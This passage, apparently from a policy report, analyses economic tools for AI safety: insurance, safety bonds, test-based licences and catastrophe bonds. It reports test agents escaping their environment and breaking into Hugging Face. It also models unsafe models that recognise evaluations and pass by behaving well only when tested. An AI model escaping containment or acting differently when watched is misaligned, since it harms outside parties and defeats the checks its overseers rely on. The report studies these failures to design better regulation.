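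The $569 figure looks better than it is, because Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with the same rules they used to set prices. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 calculated losses they reviewed, but there were no actual claims to compare them with. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, the risk score was only modestly accurate. It would rank a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

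The logs may be more useful for preventing losses. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of having a person or another safeguard step in whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. On 1,000 real coding records, this would have cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% while sending 18.8% of jobs for review. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but flagged 51.3% of jobs.

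An insurer with good logs has less need for a provider to show how risky it is by posting collateral, just as banks ask for less collateral when they know more about their borrowers. But the method works only for agents whose narrow role and limited permissions make one job resemble another. Xu and colleagues do not consider general-purpose agents insurable in this way. A faulty update to a widely used model could also cause losses for many customers at once, and accurate prices for individual jobs would not protect the insurer from that.

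### Good for the buyer, dangerous to others

Guarantees reveal the kind of quality that triggers a payment, which is usually whether the product works for its buyer. Suppose the more reliable invoice software from the first example is also easier for criminals to turn against other companies. It has a 10% chance a year of harming an outsider, while its less reliable rival has a 1% chance. If a seller must pay $10,000 each time the trigger occurs, the expected costs are:

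| What triggers the payment | Reliable for buyers, riskier for outsiders | Less reliable for buyers, safer for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the buyer | $200 | $1,000 |
| Harm to an outsider, always traced | $1,000 | $100 |
| Either, with every harm traced | $1,200 | $1,100 |
| Either, with one outsider harm in ten traced | $300 | $1,010 |

If a guarantee covers only buyers, the seller whose product is more dangerous to outsiders can offer it for less, so a regulator that took the guarantee as a sign of safety would favour the wrong company. Extending the same guarantee to outsiders doesn't solve this. If investigators trace every harm, the two sellers' costs are nearly equal, and if they trace few of the harms to outsiders, the guarantee again mostly measures reliability for buyers. A separate payment for harm to outsiders would show which seller is safer, but only if investigators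 can trace that harm.

The two kinds of quality probably overlap. An agent that resists malicious instructions protects its owner as well as strangers, and a careful engineering team may do better on both. AIUC's standard includes requirements on safety and on effects on society, but Zeltser warns that some of these requirements depend on judgment and that a company may be able to meet them with documents alone. Buyers can also gain from behaviour that harms others, for example when a sales agent wins more orders by misleading the public.

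In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A guarantee that an agent will finish its task would not necessarily pay out in such a case, since breaking into another company might help the agent finish the task. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, concludes that the victim's own cyber insurance might well cover such an attack. The operator's cyber policy might not, and its professional liability policy would generally require someone to allege that the operator had done something wrong.

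Some of the new AI policies, including Armilla's liability policy and the one Cowbell plans, cover claims by outsiders. Their premiums reflect the chance that the policyholder will have to pay, which can be much lower than the chance that it will cause harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of paying a claim but made it harder to learn from the attack. The limits are also low. Specialist insurers told Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $50m policy is weak evidence of how they manage their worst risks.

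*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives outsiders a more direct role. People affected by an agent, including those it might harm, contribute tokens for or against letting it run. The scheme gives more weight to the number of people on each side than to how much each contributes, so five supporters giving 4 tokens each outweigh one objector giving 36. The company running the agent posts a liability bond, and participants can treat its size as a sign of the company's confidence. The paper restricts the scheme to agents whose effects are reversible. Catastrophic harm is left to a separate safety limit that participants can't raise.

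## AI licences whose value depends on test results

The bonds described so far can only take money from a developer. A regulator could also pay developers that cause no harm, which would spare safe ones the cost of the bond. If it acted on test results instead of waiting for an accident, a modest fee could give developers as strong an incentive to be safe as a billion-dollar deposit, provided that the tests measure the relevant danger.

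### A bet that only a safe developer would accept

Take the two developers from the basic bond model, which have a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a prompt, traceable harm. Suppose that anyone who wants to operate must accept a bet that pays $1 if no harm occurs within a year and costs $99 if it does. The safe developer breaks even on average:

0.99 × $1 - 0.01 × $99 = $0.

The unsafe developer expects to lose $9:

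0.90 × $1 - 0.10 × $99 = -$9.

The regulator can multiply both stakes by any number and the safe developer still breaks even on average, so a large enough bet drives out the unsafe developer. In the basic example, by contrast, the smallest compulsory bond that kept out only the unsafe developer cost the safe one $60m.

Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, worked out the general principle for a buyer who doesn't know the seller's costs. After they sign the contract, a public signal related to those costs appears, such as an audit result. The buyer can do as well as if it had known the costs from the start, provided that there are at least as many possible signals as types of seller. Two signals, harm and no harm, are therefore enough for two types. With fewer signals than types, the buyer can still do as well if one signal becomes more likely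 as the seller's type rises, and its probability levels off faster than the seller's cost does.

*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) gives formulas for the payments. Suppose a job costs some sellers $10m and others $14m. A later audit finds high costs for 80% of the high-cost sellers and 40% of the low-cost ones. The buyer pays $14m to a seller that claims high costs, then adds $2m if the audit finds high costs and deducts $8m if it does not. High-cost sellers break even on average. A low-cost seller that lied would gain $4m on the price and expect to lose $4m on the audit, so it has no reason to lie.

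The stakes depend on how informative the audit is. If it showed high costs for 60% of high-cost sellers and 50% of low-cost ones, the buyer would have to pay $16m when the audit confirmed a seller's claim of high costs and deduct $24m when it did not.

### When a developer can lose only so much

Few companies could pay penalties of the necessary size. If the most a developer can lose is L, a bet that is fair to the safe developer costs the unsafe one, on average,

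L(p_U - p_S)/(1 - p_S).

With the usual probabilities, the unsafe developer's expected loss is at most one eleventh of L, or about $91m if L is $1bn. It would stay, because permission to operate was worth $150m to it in the basic example. The penalty needed to drive it out is $1,650m. If investigators trace only one harm in ten, a $1bn penalty costs the developer $9m on average, and the penalty needed rises to more than $16bn.

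A developer may also have to deposit its stake in advance to prove that it can pay. If the carrying cost were 5%, the regulator would have to raise the reward to keep the safe developer from losing money, so the public would in effect pay that developer's carrying cost. A one-year deposit of about $1,570m and a reward of $95m would then drive out the unsafe developer.

Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, studied a regulator that can impose only limited losses on a firm. When several signals are possible, a scheme that rewards the firm after one signal and punishes it equally after any other is usually the easiest to fit within the limit. Danau and Vinella found cases in which three levels of profit work better than two, because terms designed for a middling firm must not attract better or worse firms.

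If no scheme fits, the regulator must give something up. Suppose a seller in the audit example can lose at most $5m. The fair reward then drops to $1.25m, and a cheap seller gains $1.5m by falsely claiming to be expensive. The buyer must either let cheap sellers keep $1.5m of extra profit or buy less from expensive ones, which makes the lie less attractive.

The limit on penalties may itself depend on the contract. *Endogenous Punishments in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information* (Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz, 2005) considers a firm with little wealth, whose largest possible penalty depends on how much it trades. An AI start-up whose main asset is its licence likewise has more to lose if the licence lets it serve more customers. A regulator might be tempted to license it more widely so that it can threaten a larger penalty. Kessler and colleagues also show that an extra signal can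 make the distortions worse and raise the informed party's profit, so a developer may gain by releasing more information about itself.

A seller can also use the profit from a contract to fund its stake. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) presents a model in which the sellers with the lowest costs earn enough to post a bond and then make the best possible effort. The buyer may have to offer identical terms to all the least efficient sellers. But as with wealthy borrowers, the AI developer with the most to stake may not be the safest.

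### Why one contract can beat a menu

Suppose a government agency offers AI developers two contracts. The first pays $5m, plus $3m if no harm occurs. The second pays $8.2m if no harm occurs and nothing otherwise.

| | $5m plus $3m if no harm | $8.2m if no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer's expected pay | $7.97m | $8.12m |
| Unsafe developer's expected pay | $7.70m | $7.38m |

The safe developer chooses the second contract and the unsafe developer chooses the first, so the agency can tell from their choices which one is safe. But the agency would do better to withdraw the first contract. The unsafe developer would then accept the second, because it cannot lose money on it. If the developer took no more care than it does now, this would cost the agency $0.32m less. With $8.2m at stake instead of $3m, the developer would also have more reason to be careful.

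Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, prove that when there are only two outcomes, the buyer's best choice is a single contract that pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure. They assume that the contractor's effort is hidden, that the contractor cares only about its average earnings and that it can never be made to pay the buyer. A menu of contracts could still sort contractors, but the buyer would pay more for the sorting than it gained.

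A regulator might accept that expense because it wants to know which developers are unsafe. But if payments can't be negative, developers have no reason to refuse a contract of this kind, so it can't drive the unsafe ones out.

The menus of loans described earlier are consistent with this. A borrower that pledges a building can end up with less than it started with. If the bank withdrew one of its loans, some borrowers might leave rather than accept the other. Borrowers in Bester's model also make no hidden choice of effort. Gottlieb and Moreira give an example in which a menu becomes optimal once the buyer can observe effort. A bank with competitors also cannot simply withdraw its least profitable loan.

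The result also depends on there being only two outcomes. With three or more, success may produce different results for different contractors, and offering each a separate contract can be the cheapest way to motivate them. An AI test can produce many results, and an entry fee gives the developer something to lose. A licence that combines such a test with an entry fee therefore has more scope to sort developers.

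### From drug trials to AI licences

Drug approval already works roughly like this. Suppose a clinical trial costs $10m, approval is worth $1bn, and the regulator approves 5% of useless drugs. A company with a useless drug can expect to earn $50m from a $10m trial, so running the trial is profitable on average. To deter such companies, the regulator must approve no more than 1% of useless drugs, which is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. The standard has to be stricter for more profitable drugs.

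Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, developed this way of designing approval rules. The company pays to enter and chooses from a menu of rewards that depend on its trial data. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, explain that a company with a useless drug cannot expect to profit if the reward is the entry cost multiplied by an e-value. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that averages no more than 1 when the drug is useless. It can be much higher when the drug works, so a company with a good drug has reason to enter. Chen, Hossain and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, keep the simpler rule that a drug either passes or fails, and ask how strict the threshold should be when companies anticipate it.

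Chugg and colleagues extend the method to evidence that arrives gradually. If the entry cost is $10m, the regulator could allow $100m of sales once the evidence reaches a value of 20, and another $500m once it reaches 100. For a useless drug, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, and of reaching 100 at most one in 100, however long the trial continues. Each reward is therefore worth at most $5m on average to a company with a useless drug, so the company cannot expect to recover more than the $10m it paid.

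An AI regulator could likewise let a developer serve more customers as evidence of safety builds up. In this version, though, the regulator cannot withdraw a reward it has already granted. If later tests go badly, the limit on the number of customers stays where it is.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, by Singh and colleagues, applies the approach to AI. It assumes that the regulator can see a model's answers but not its inner workings. A provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The results of the tests then determine what the licence is worth, for instance by setting the highest price at which the provider may sell its service. No licence can be worth less than zero or more than a fixed cap. The menu has to meet two requirements:

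- **Obedience:** no licence is worth more than the fee, on average, to a provider that breaks the rule. Such providers stay out.
- **Feasibility:** every provider that complies can find a licence worth more than the fee. Such providers enter.

Suppose the fee is $15m and the licence is worth the full cap of $250m to a developer that passes the test and nothing to one that fails. To deter developers of unsafe models, the test must pass at most 6% of those models. If it passes 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, the licence is worth $237.5m on average to a safe developer and $12.5m to an unsafe one, so only the safe developer would pay the fee.

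Suppose instead that the regulator had no test and based the licence on whether the model caused harm in its first year. To keep out the unsafe developer, the licence could be worth at most $16.7m after a harmless year. It would then be worth $16.5m on average to the safe developer, a profit of only $1.5m on the $15m fee. To raise that profit to $100m, the regulator would have to charge a fee of $1bn, and the licence would in effect be a bond again. With a good test, much less money has to be at stake, because the two developers' test results differ far more than their chances of a harmless year.

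A test also catches unsafe developers that wrongly believe their models are safe. Such a developer will pay the fee but fail the test 95% of the time, whereas under a bond it could operate until it caused harm.

A test can be too strict as well as too lenient. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues set the fee at 15% of the licence's maximum value. Non-compliant providers all entered once the test passed more than 15% of them. The strictest tests passed less than 15% of compliant providers too, so nobody entered.

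This arithmetic assumes that a licence is worth the same to safe and unsafe developers. In the basic example, permission was worth 1.5 times as much to the unsafe developer. If skipping precautions raises the value of a licence by the same factor, the test must pass no more than 4% of unsafe models, instead of 6%.

### A licence that grows with each answer

The regulator does not have to choose a single pass mark. In another version of the scheme, the licence starts out worth the fee and changes after each test question. If C is the fee, h_i is the score on question i and τ is the average score that the rule requires a model to exceed, the value after n questions is

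C × [1 + λ_1(h_1 - τ)] × ... × [1 + λ_n(h_n - τ)],

up to the cap. Before each question, the provider chooses λ_i, which is how much it bets on a good answer.

Suppose the rule is that a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. A refusal scores 1 and a dangerous answer scores 0. If the provider sets λ at 0.5, each refusal raises the value of the licence by 5% and each dangerous answer cuts it by 45%. If the model refuses exactly 90% of the time, the licence neither gains nor loses value on average. If it gives ten dangerous answers to 100 questions, a licence bought for a $15m fee ends up worth about $3m. If it gives only one, the licence reaches the $250m cap.

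This bet requires the provider to support its own claim, and the regulator does not need to know in advance how good the model is. But borderline models need very long tests. With the best choice of λ, a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests typically reaches the cap after about 40 questions, while one that refuses 91% needs about 4,900.

### Two bad models that pass together

The main theorem in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* identifies which rules a regulator can enforce in this way. It concerns each model's evidence distribution, which is the probability that the model produces each possible test result. A menu that keeps out every non-compliant provider and admits every compliant one exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes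 its boundary, so a model exactly on the borderline counts as non-compliant.

A rule that is not convex lets a provider combine two bad models into an acceptable one. Suppose a model fails if it gives harmful answers to 5% or more of requests about biological weapons, or to 5% or more of requests about hacking. A provider has two models that both fail, and sends each request to one of them at random:

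| | Harmful answers about weapons | Harmful answers about hacking | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests, half of each kind | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0% | 40 | No |
| Model B | 0% | 8% | 40 | No |
| Random mixture | 4% | 4% | 40 | Yes |

The mixture meets the rule although it gives as many harmful answers as either model alone. A single model with a 4% rate on both kinds of request would produce the same results, so the regulator can't refuse to license the mixture without also turning away that compliant model. A longer test would not help, because even if it distinguished the mixture from models A and B, the regulator would then license the mixture.

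Suppose a licence's value depends on one randomly chosen test result and is at most $15m, on average, to a provider using model A and to one using model B. Its value to a provider that picks between the models at random is an average of those two values, so it is also at most $15m. A licence that deters providers from using either model therefore also deters them from using any mixture of the two. Conversely, if the set of non-compliant models is closed and convex, then for any compliant model there is a way to score the results that gives it a higher average than every non-compliant model. The regulator can turn that score into a licence that is worth, on average, more than the fee to a provider using the compliant model and at most the fee to one using any non-compliant model.

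Checklists usually do not meet this condition. Each item may define a convex set of failures, but a provider is non-compliant if it fails any item, and the union of several convex sets is usually not convex. Rules about a model's accuracy on whichever group it serves worst have the same problem, as do some rules about fairness between subgroups. If each test has a convex set of failures, a rule that a model must pass at least one of them does meet the condition, because the models that fail all of them also form a convex set.

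Singh and colleagues suggest two ways round the problem. The regulator can ban every mixture of non-compliant models as well as the models themselves. In the example, this means requiring the two rates of harmful answers to add up to less than 5%. That rule excludes the mixture, but it also excludes a model with a 3% rate on each kind of request, which would have passed the original checklist. Or the regulator can set a limit on a weighted average of the results. This is enforceable, but it lets a provider make up for bad answers about weapons with good ones about hacking.

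The dilemma arises because the regulator sees only the service's answers. If it could look inside the service, it could examine each model separately and reject both. A surety or an insurer that demanded internal access might therefore be able to enforce a checklist that a regulator relying on outside tests could not.

### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues first simulated a provider that mixes banned models. Each of the three banned models produced a different one of the three possible test results 30% of the time, and the other two 35% of the time each. By choosing among the models at random, the provider produced each result a third of the time. A regulator that compared the results with each banned model separately granted a licence, because the mixture differed from all three. When the regulator also banned every mixture of these models, the provider had no reason to enter.

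The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images that a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so an ordinary model tends to rely on the background. The regulator wanted to keep such models out. A compliant provider used a training method designed to improve results on the kinds of image a model handles worst.

The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. The regulator used the first 300 images to set its baseline. After that, the compliant provider's licence rose in value to the cap, while the ordinary model's provider never recovered its fee. Nearly all the difference came from birds against unusual backgrounds, which made up half of the test images but only 5% of the training images. A test that resembled the training data would probably have needed about ten times as many images.

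The regulator in this experiment defined non-compliance by taking an ordinary model with this fault and mixing it with random guesses. A regulator of advanced AI would seldom have the advantage of starting with an example of the dangerous model it wanted to keep out.

In the third experiment, the regulator had no such example. It required a model's positive prediction rates for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points, a very lax standard of fairness. The test compared one prediction from each group at a time and counted how often they disagreed. The test preserved obedience but discouraged some compliant providers. Simulated providers entered when their true gap was 45 points, but those with a gap of 50 points might stay out.

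Two predictions can disagree by chance. One group received positive predictions 10% of the time. If the gap between the groups is 50 points, the other group's rate is 60%, and a pair of predictions, one from each group, disagrees 58% of the time. This is just under the test's limit of 60%, so evidence of compliance builds up very slowly. With a gap of 55 points, the predictions disagree 62% of the time, so the test treats a compliant model as non-compliant however long it runs.

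### Rare harms and models that recognise tests

The Waterbirds regulator could show a model hundreds of images of the kind that caused mistakes. Catastrophes are much harder to test for. Suppose one model does something disastrous in one request out of 10,000 and another in one out of 100,000. It would take about 31,000 test results without a disaster to provide enough evidence that a model is the safer one to raise its licence from $15m to $250m. Testers can look for more frequent warning signs, such as answers that help with weapons, but a model that shows none could still be dangerous in ways that nobody tested.

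Watching the model in use does not solve the problem quickly either. A year without harm is 99% likely for the safe developer and 90% likely for the unsafe one, so it multiplies the evidence by only 1.1. The licence would take about 30 harmless years to reach the cap, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

Some recent AI models also show signs of recognising when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well only during tests can get the same results as a safe one. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the test a fifth of the time and then passes as often as a safe model does. This raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 23%. The $250m licence is then worth $57.5m on average to its developer, well above the $15m fee, so the developer would have reason to apply unless the regulator knew about the problem and reduced the licence's value to $65m. That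 reduction would also lower a safe developer's expected return to about $62m.

Developers can also game a test themselves. The scheme deters a developer only if it must pay the fee before it knows the result. If the regulator reuses public questions, a developer can privately test 20 unsafe models, each with a 5% chance of passing. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer needs to pay the fee only for that one. New or secret questions would prevent this, although a developer could still train its model to do well on the kind of question it expects.

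Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume rational providers and apply only on average, before the results are known. A reckless developer may enter anyway, and an unsafe model that passes the tests by chance receives a real licence. They also warn that the cost of proving compliance could favour large companies. A safe start-up may be unable to raise $15m for the fee, just as a safe borrower may own too little to pledge as collateral.

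### When the model changes after the test

A test result describes the model the regulator tested, but customers may later receive a different one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the terms of six AI providers and found no contract that guaranteed a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. Four of the providers document general model names that they redirect to newer versions over time. Four also offer fixed versions, but changes to how a provider runs a model can alter its answers even when the model stays the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, such changes happen a few times a year.

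Providers also have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that common ways of paying for results may not prevent this, because customers can leave at any time. If a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives a single payment whichever model it uses. In the test data that Velasevic and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% of the time, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. On those figures, a success costs about 2.75 times as much with Opus, so the provider would make more profit with Sonnet.

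Paying only if every task succeeds also doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first failure. The provider then knows it won't be paid and has no reason to use the better model. Velasevic and colleagues find that the contract with the smallest maximum payment ties pay to the accumulated evidence about which model the provider is using. This gives the provider a reason to keep using the better model whenever the customer might leave. The contract costs more when the two models are harder to tell apart or differ more in cost.

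A regulator could use the same method to check that a developer still runs the licensed model. It would have to test the service that customers receive, using questions that look like ordinary use, and be able to reduce the licence's value if the results got worse. The regulator would still need tens of thousands of answers to notice a dangerous change that shows up in one request out of 10,000.

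## Catastrophe bonds for frontier AI developers

A licence fee or a deposit of a few hundred million dollars would cover only part of the damage from a large catastrophe. Investors could supply more through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Two proposals from 2026 would let frontier developers, which train the most advanced AI models, use them too. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists catastrophe bonds among the instruments that might cover the largest AI risks, alongside a mutual insurer owned by developers and government backstops. Unlike a safety bond, however, a catastrophe bond takes investors' money rather than the developer's when harm occurs.

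### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $100m of cover against a severe hurricane. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells a three-year catastrophe bond to investors and puts their $100m into safe assets such as Treasury bills. The investors receive the interest on those assets plus a yearly coupon, which the insurer pays much like a premium. If no hurricane meets the bond's trigger conditions within three years, they get their $100m back. If one does, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims.

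In early 2026, the catastrophe bond market was on course to reach $70bn that year. Investors were earning about 6.5% a year above the Treasury rate, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*. At that rate, the insurer in the example pays $6.5m a year. If the chance of a qualifying hurricane is 2% a year, investors lose an average of $2m a year, so they are well paid for the risk.

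An AI developer could sponsor a catastrophe bond in the same way. The money would be in place before any harm occurred, so victims could collect it even if the developer went bankrupt. The developer would also not have to lock up its own cash.

### What return would investors demand?

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for harm from AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Each developer would write its own trigger, and independent auditors would rate the risk. The paper includes a model of the return investors would want.

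Let π be the probability that the trigger occurs. A safe asset pays back r per dollar, and the catastrophe bond pays back R if the trigger does not occur and nothing if it does. An investor who ends up with w dollars has utility 1 - exp(-aw), where a measures aversion to risk. Losing everything gives a utility of zero, so the investor is indifferent between the two assets when

(1 - π)(1 - exp(-aR)) = 1 - exp(-ar).

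Solving for R gives

R = (1/a) ln[(1 - π)/(exp(-ar) - π)].

With a = 1 and r = 1.04, R is about 1.06 if investors put the risk at 1%, 1.08 at 2% and 1.27 at 10%. Above about 35%, no return is high enough to persuade them to invest. An investor who was indifferent to risk would accept 1.16 at 10%, so the other 0.11 is compensation for uncertainty. On a $500m catastrophe bond, a developer rated a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk would pay about $104m more a year.

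In the model, π depends on how good or bad investors expect the system's effects to be on average, and on how uncertain they are. If they score the expected effect at 0 and the trigger at -4, raising the model's measure of uncertainty from 1 to 1.8 increases π from 1.8% to 9.8%. A developer could therefore lower its costs just by making its system easier to understand, as long as investors expected its effects to be better than the trigger level.

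However, the model contains no private information. Papyshev and colleagues assume that even the developer doesn't know the true probabilities, and R reflects only what investors perceive. If auditors give a safe and an unsafe developer the same rating, both pay investors the same return.

Letting developers write their own triggers creates another difficulty. A narrow trigger makes investors less likely to lose their money, so it lowers R in the paper's own model, even though, according to the paper, investors will demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow. A developer required to have a catastrophe bond could save money by choosing a trigger that would almost never occur. One that wanted the cover could include a harm that it knew to be more likely than investors realised.

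### A coupon that depends on a safety index

Reti and Weil set out the other proposal in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Each developer would pay a basic coupon plus a surcharge that rose or fell with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The index would draw on work by organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence.

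Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. Investors would want a further four to six times that amount for taking a new and poorly understood risk, which brings the coupon to between 10% and 14%. If five large developers each paid about $10m a year, the total of $50m would support between $350m and $500m of collateral. They think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

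The initial sum of $500m is small for a catastrophe. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, property damage from a single incident counts as catastrophic if it exceeds $1bn, so $500m would cover less than half of the smallest such loss. The sum is also small for the developers. Anthropic's revenue was $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November. At that rate, the company takes in $10m in about 80 minutes and $500m in less than three days.

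Investors may also want a higher return than they would on a hurricane bond, because a disaster caused by AI would probably bring down technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this risk by betting against those shares.

### Why sponsoring one reveals little

The two developers in the basic bond model have a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a prompt, traceable harm. If both pay a catastrophe bond coupon of 12 cents per dollar, their costs are the same whether or not harm occurs, because the investors bear the loss. The cost ratio is 1, so requiring the bonds cannot distinguish the safer developer from the riskier one.

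A voluntary scheme could mainly attract unsafe developers. If developers would otherwise have to compensate victims themselves, each dollar of cover saves a safe developer 1 cent on average and an unsafe one 10 cents. At a coupon of 6 cents, only the unsafe developer would gain. Investors who realised this would raise the coupon, as in Akerlof's market for lemons. A safe developer might still want cover to avoid bankruptcy, but investors couldn't tell from the purchase that it was safe. A judgment-proof developer has even less reason to buy, as with ordinary liability insurance.

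The principal belongs to the investors, so the risk of losing it does not give the developer a reason to reduce risk, although Papyshev and colleagues count that loss among the incentives to do so. The developer's incentive comes from the coupon, and only to the extent that auditors notice what the developer does. More cover also creates more moral hazard, as Trout points out about insurance generally.

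### What a developer can show by keeping part of the risk

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, studied an entrepreneur who knows more than investors about a project's prospects. The entrepreneur wants to sell most of the project to spread the risk. Keeping a large share is less attractive if the project is poor, so investors can treat a larger retained share as evidence of quality and pay more for the rest.

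A developer could likewise put up part of a catastrophe bond's collateral itself. Suppose tying up its own money costs 5 cents per dollar a year and outside investors charge 12 cents whatever the developer keeps:

| Share of collateral the developer provides | Safe developer's cost per dollar of cover | Unsafe developer's cost per dollar of cover | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 cents | 12 cents | 1 |
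| 10% | 11.4 cents | 12.3 cents | 1.08 |
| 50% | 9 cents | 13.5 cents | 1.5 |
| All | 6 cents | 15 cents | 2.5 |

If developers could choose how much of the collateral to provide, the safe developer would provide all of it and the unsafe one would provide none. But a safe start-up with a carrying cost of 15% would also leave all the collateral to investors, and so would look unsafe.

If investors set their price according to how much of the cover a developer funds itself, a safe developer need not fund all of it. Suppose investors charge exactly the expected loss, which is 1 cent a year per dollar of cover for a developer they believe is safe and 10 cents for any other. An unsafe developer can then buy $100m of cover for $10m a year. To pass as safe, it would have to put up as much of its own money as safe developers do, which stops being worthwhile at about $64m. A safe developer that puts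 up that much therefore shows investors that it is safe, at an expected cost of $4.2m a year, compared with $6m for posting the whole $100m itself.

This works only if investors don't charge much more than the expected loss. If they charged twice the expected loss, the unsafe developer would have to pay $20m to transfer all the risk, but only $15m to provide all the collateral. Posing as safe by keeping any smaller share of the risk would cost it less than either option. Reti and Weil expect investors to charge five to seven times the expected loss.

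Retained risk can also make a developer more careful, which is why insurers use deductibles and copayments. In the basic example, though, a developer needed about $556m of its own money at stake before it would give up shortcuts worth $50m. That is more than the entire pool that five developers would initially share under Reti and Weil's proposal. A wealthy developer would also remain liable for damage above the catastrophe bond's limit, which may give it a stronger reason to be careful than the retained share does.

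### Can investors find out for themselves?

The best reply on behalf of both proposals is that audits and prices might reveal how safe a developer is even if its choice of terms doesn't. People who could lose hundreds of millions of dollars have good reason to investigate. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar point about liability insurers, which lose money if they charge too little and lose clients if they charge too much. Reti and Weil would require developers to publish measures of risk and admit outside auditors before investors could buy the bonds. If the auditors could tell a 1% risk from a 10% one, the difference in price would give the developer a strong incentive to reduce risk, even though it had no principal at stake.

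Such an audit would be hard to do well. Papyshev and colleagues propose that auditors certify how a developer manages risk, without trying to predict unexpected behaviour. To limit conflicts of interest, a neutral body could assign auditors in rotation, and auditors would be barred from selling the developer other services. But a developer could have excellent procedures and still train a dangerous model.

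The surcharge would also have to be large enough to influence the developer's behaviour. If a better score cut a developer's coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4m a year on $100m of cover. For that saving to outweigh shortcuts worth $50m, the developer would need more than $1.25bn of cover. According to his AI Frontiers author page, Daniel Reti is chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has an interest in how the index develops.

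Investors would also lack a record of past losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying a US Treasury exercise for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4m to $7m a year. Investors could use a version for AI to estimate how much damage a catastrophe might do, but they would still need to know how likely each developer was to cause one.

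Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell catastrophe bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could also reflect wider conditions in the insurance market. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reports that the main institutional market had seen no new cyber catastrophe bonds that year by September, and attributes this to such conditions.

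### Three kinds of trigger

Reti and Weil compare three ways to decide when investors lose their money. A court judgment is the most accurate, but victims may wait years for it, and the collateral would have to stay locked up until then. If that costs investors 5% a year, a three-year case would cost them 15 cents per dollar of collateral, which they would recover through a higher coupon.

A bond can pay out sooner if its trigger is a measured event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources. But it is difficult to choose an event that closely matches the harm. If the match is poor, investors could lose money after a harmless incident, or victims could receive nothing after a serious one.

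The trigger could also be total losses from AI across the industry, which would avoid disputes over attribution, as a shared trigger would for safety bonds. Reti and Weil accept that this could weaken each developer's incentive to be safe, but hope that individual surcharges would make up for it. They also suggest a combination in which a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. That would secure the money quickly, although victims would still have to wait.

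Whether a developer wants the trigger to be met also depends on whose money is at stake. A developer has a reason to hide an incident if it would lose its own deposit, but more reason to report one, and perhaps exaggerate it, if investors' money would pay its legal bills. A developer that retains part of the risk is less tempted to exaggerate but has some reason to keep quiet.

### The World Bank's pandemic catastrophe bonds

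Papyshev and colleagues say that triggers based on outside statistics reduce disputes and speed up payment, and they cite the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility as an example of such triggers. The facility used catastrophe bonds and similar contracts called swaps to raise money for poor countries during an outbreak. Its experience in 2020 supports the claim of fewer disputes better than the claim of faster payment.

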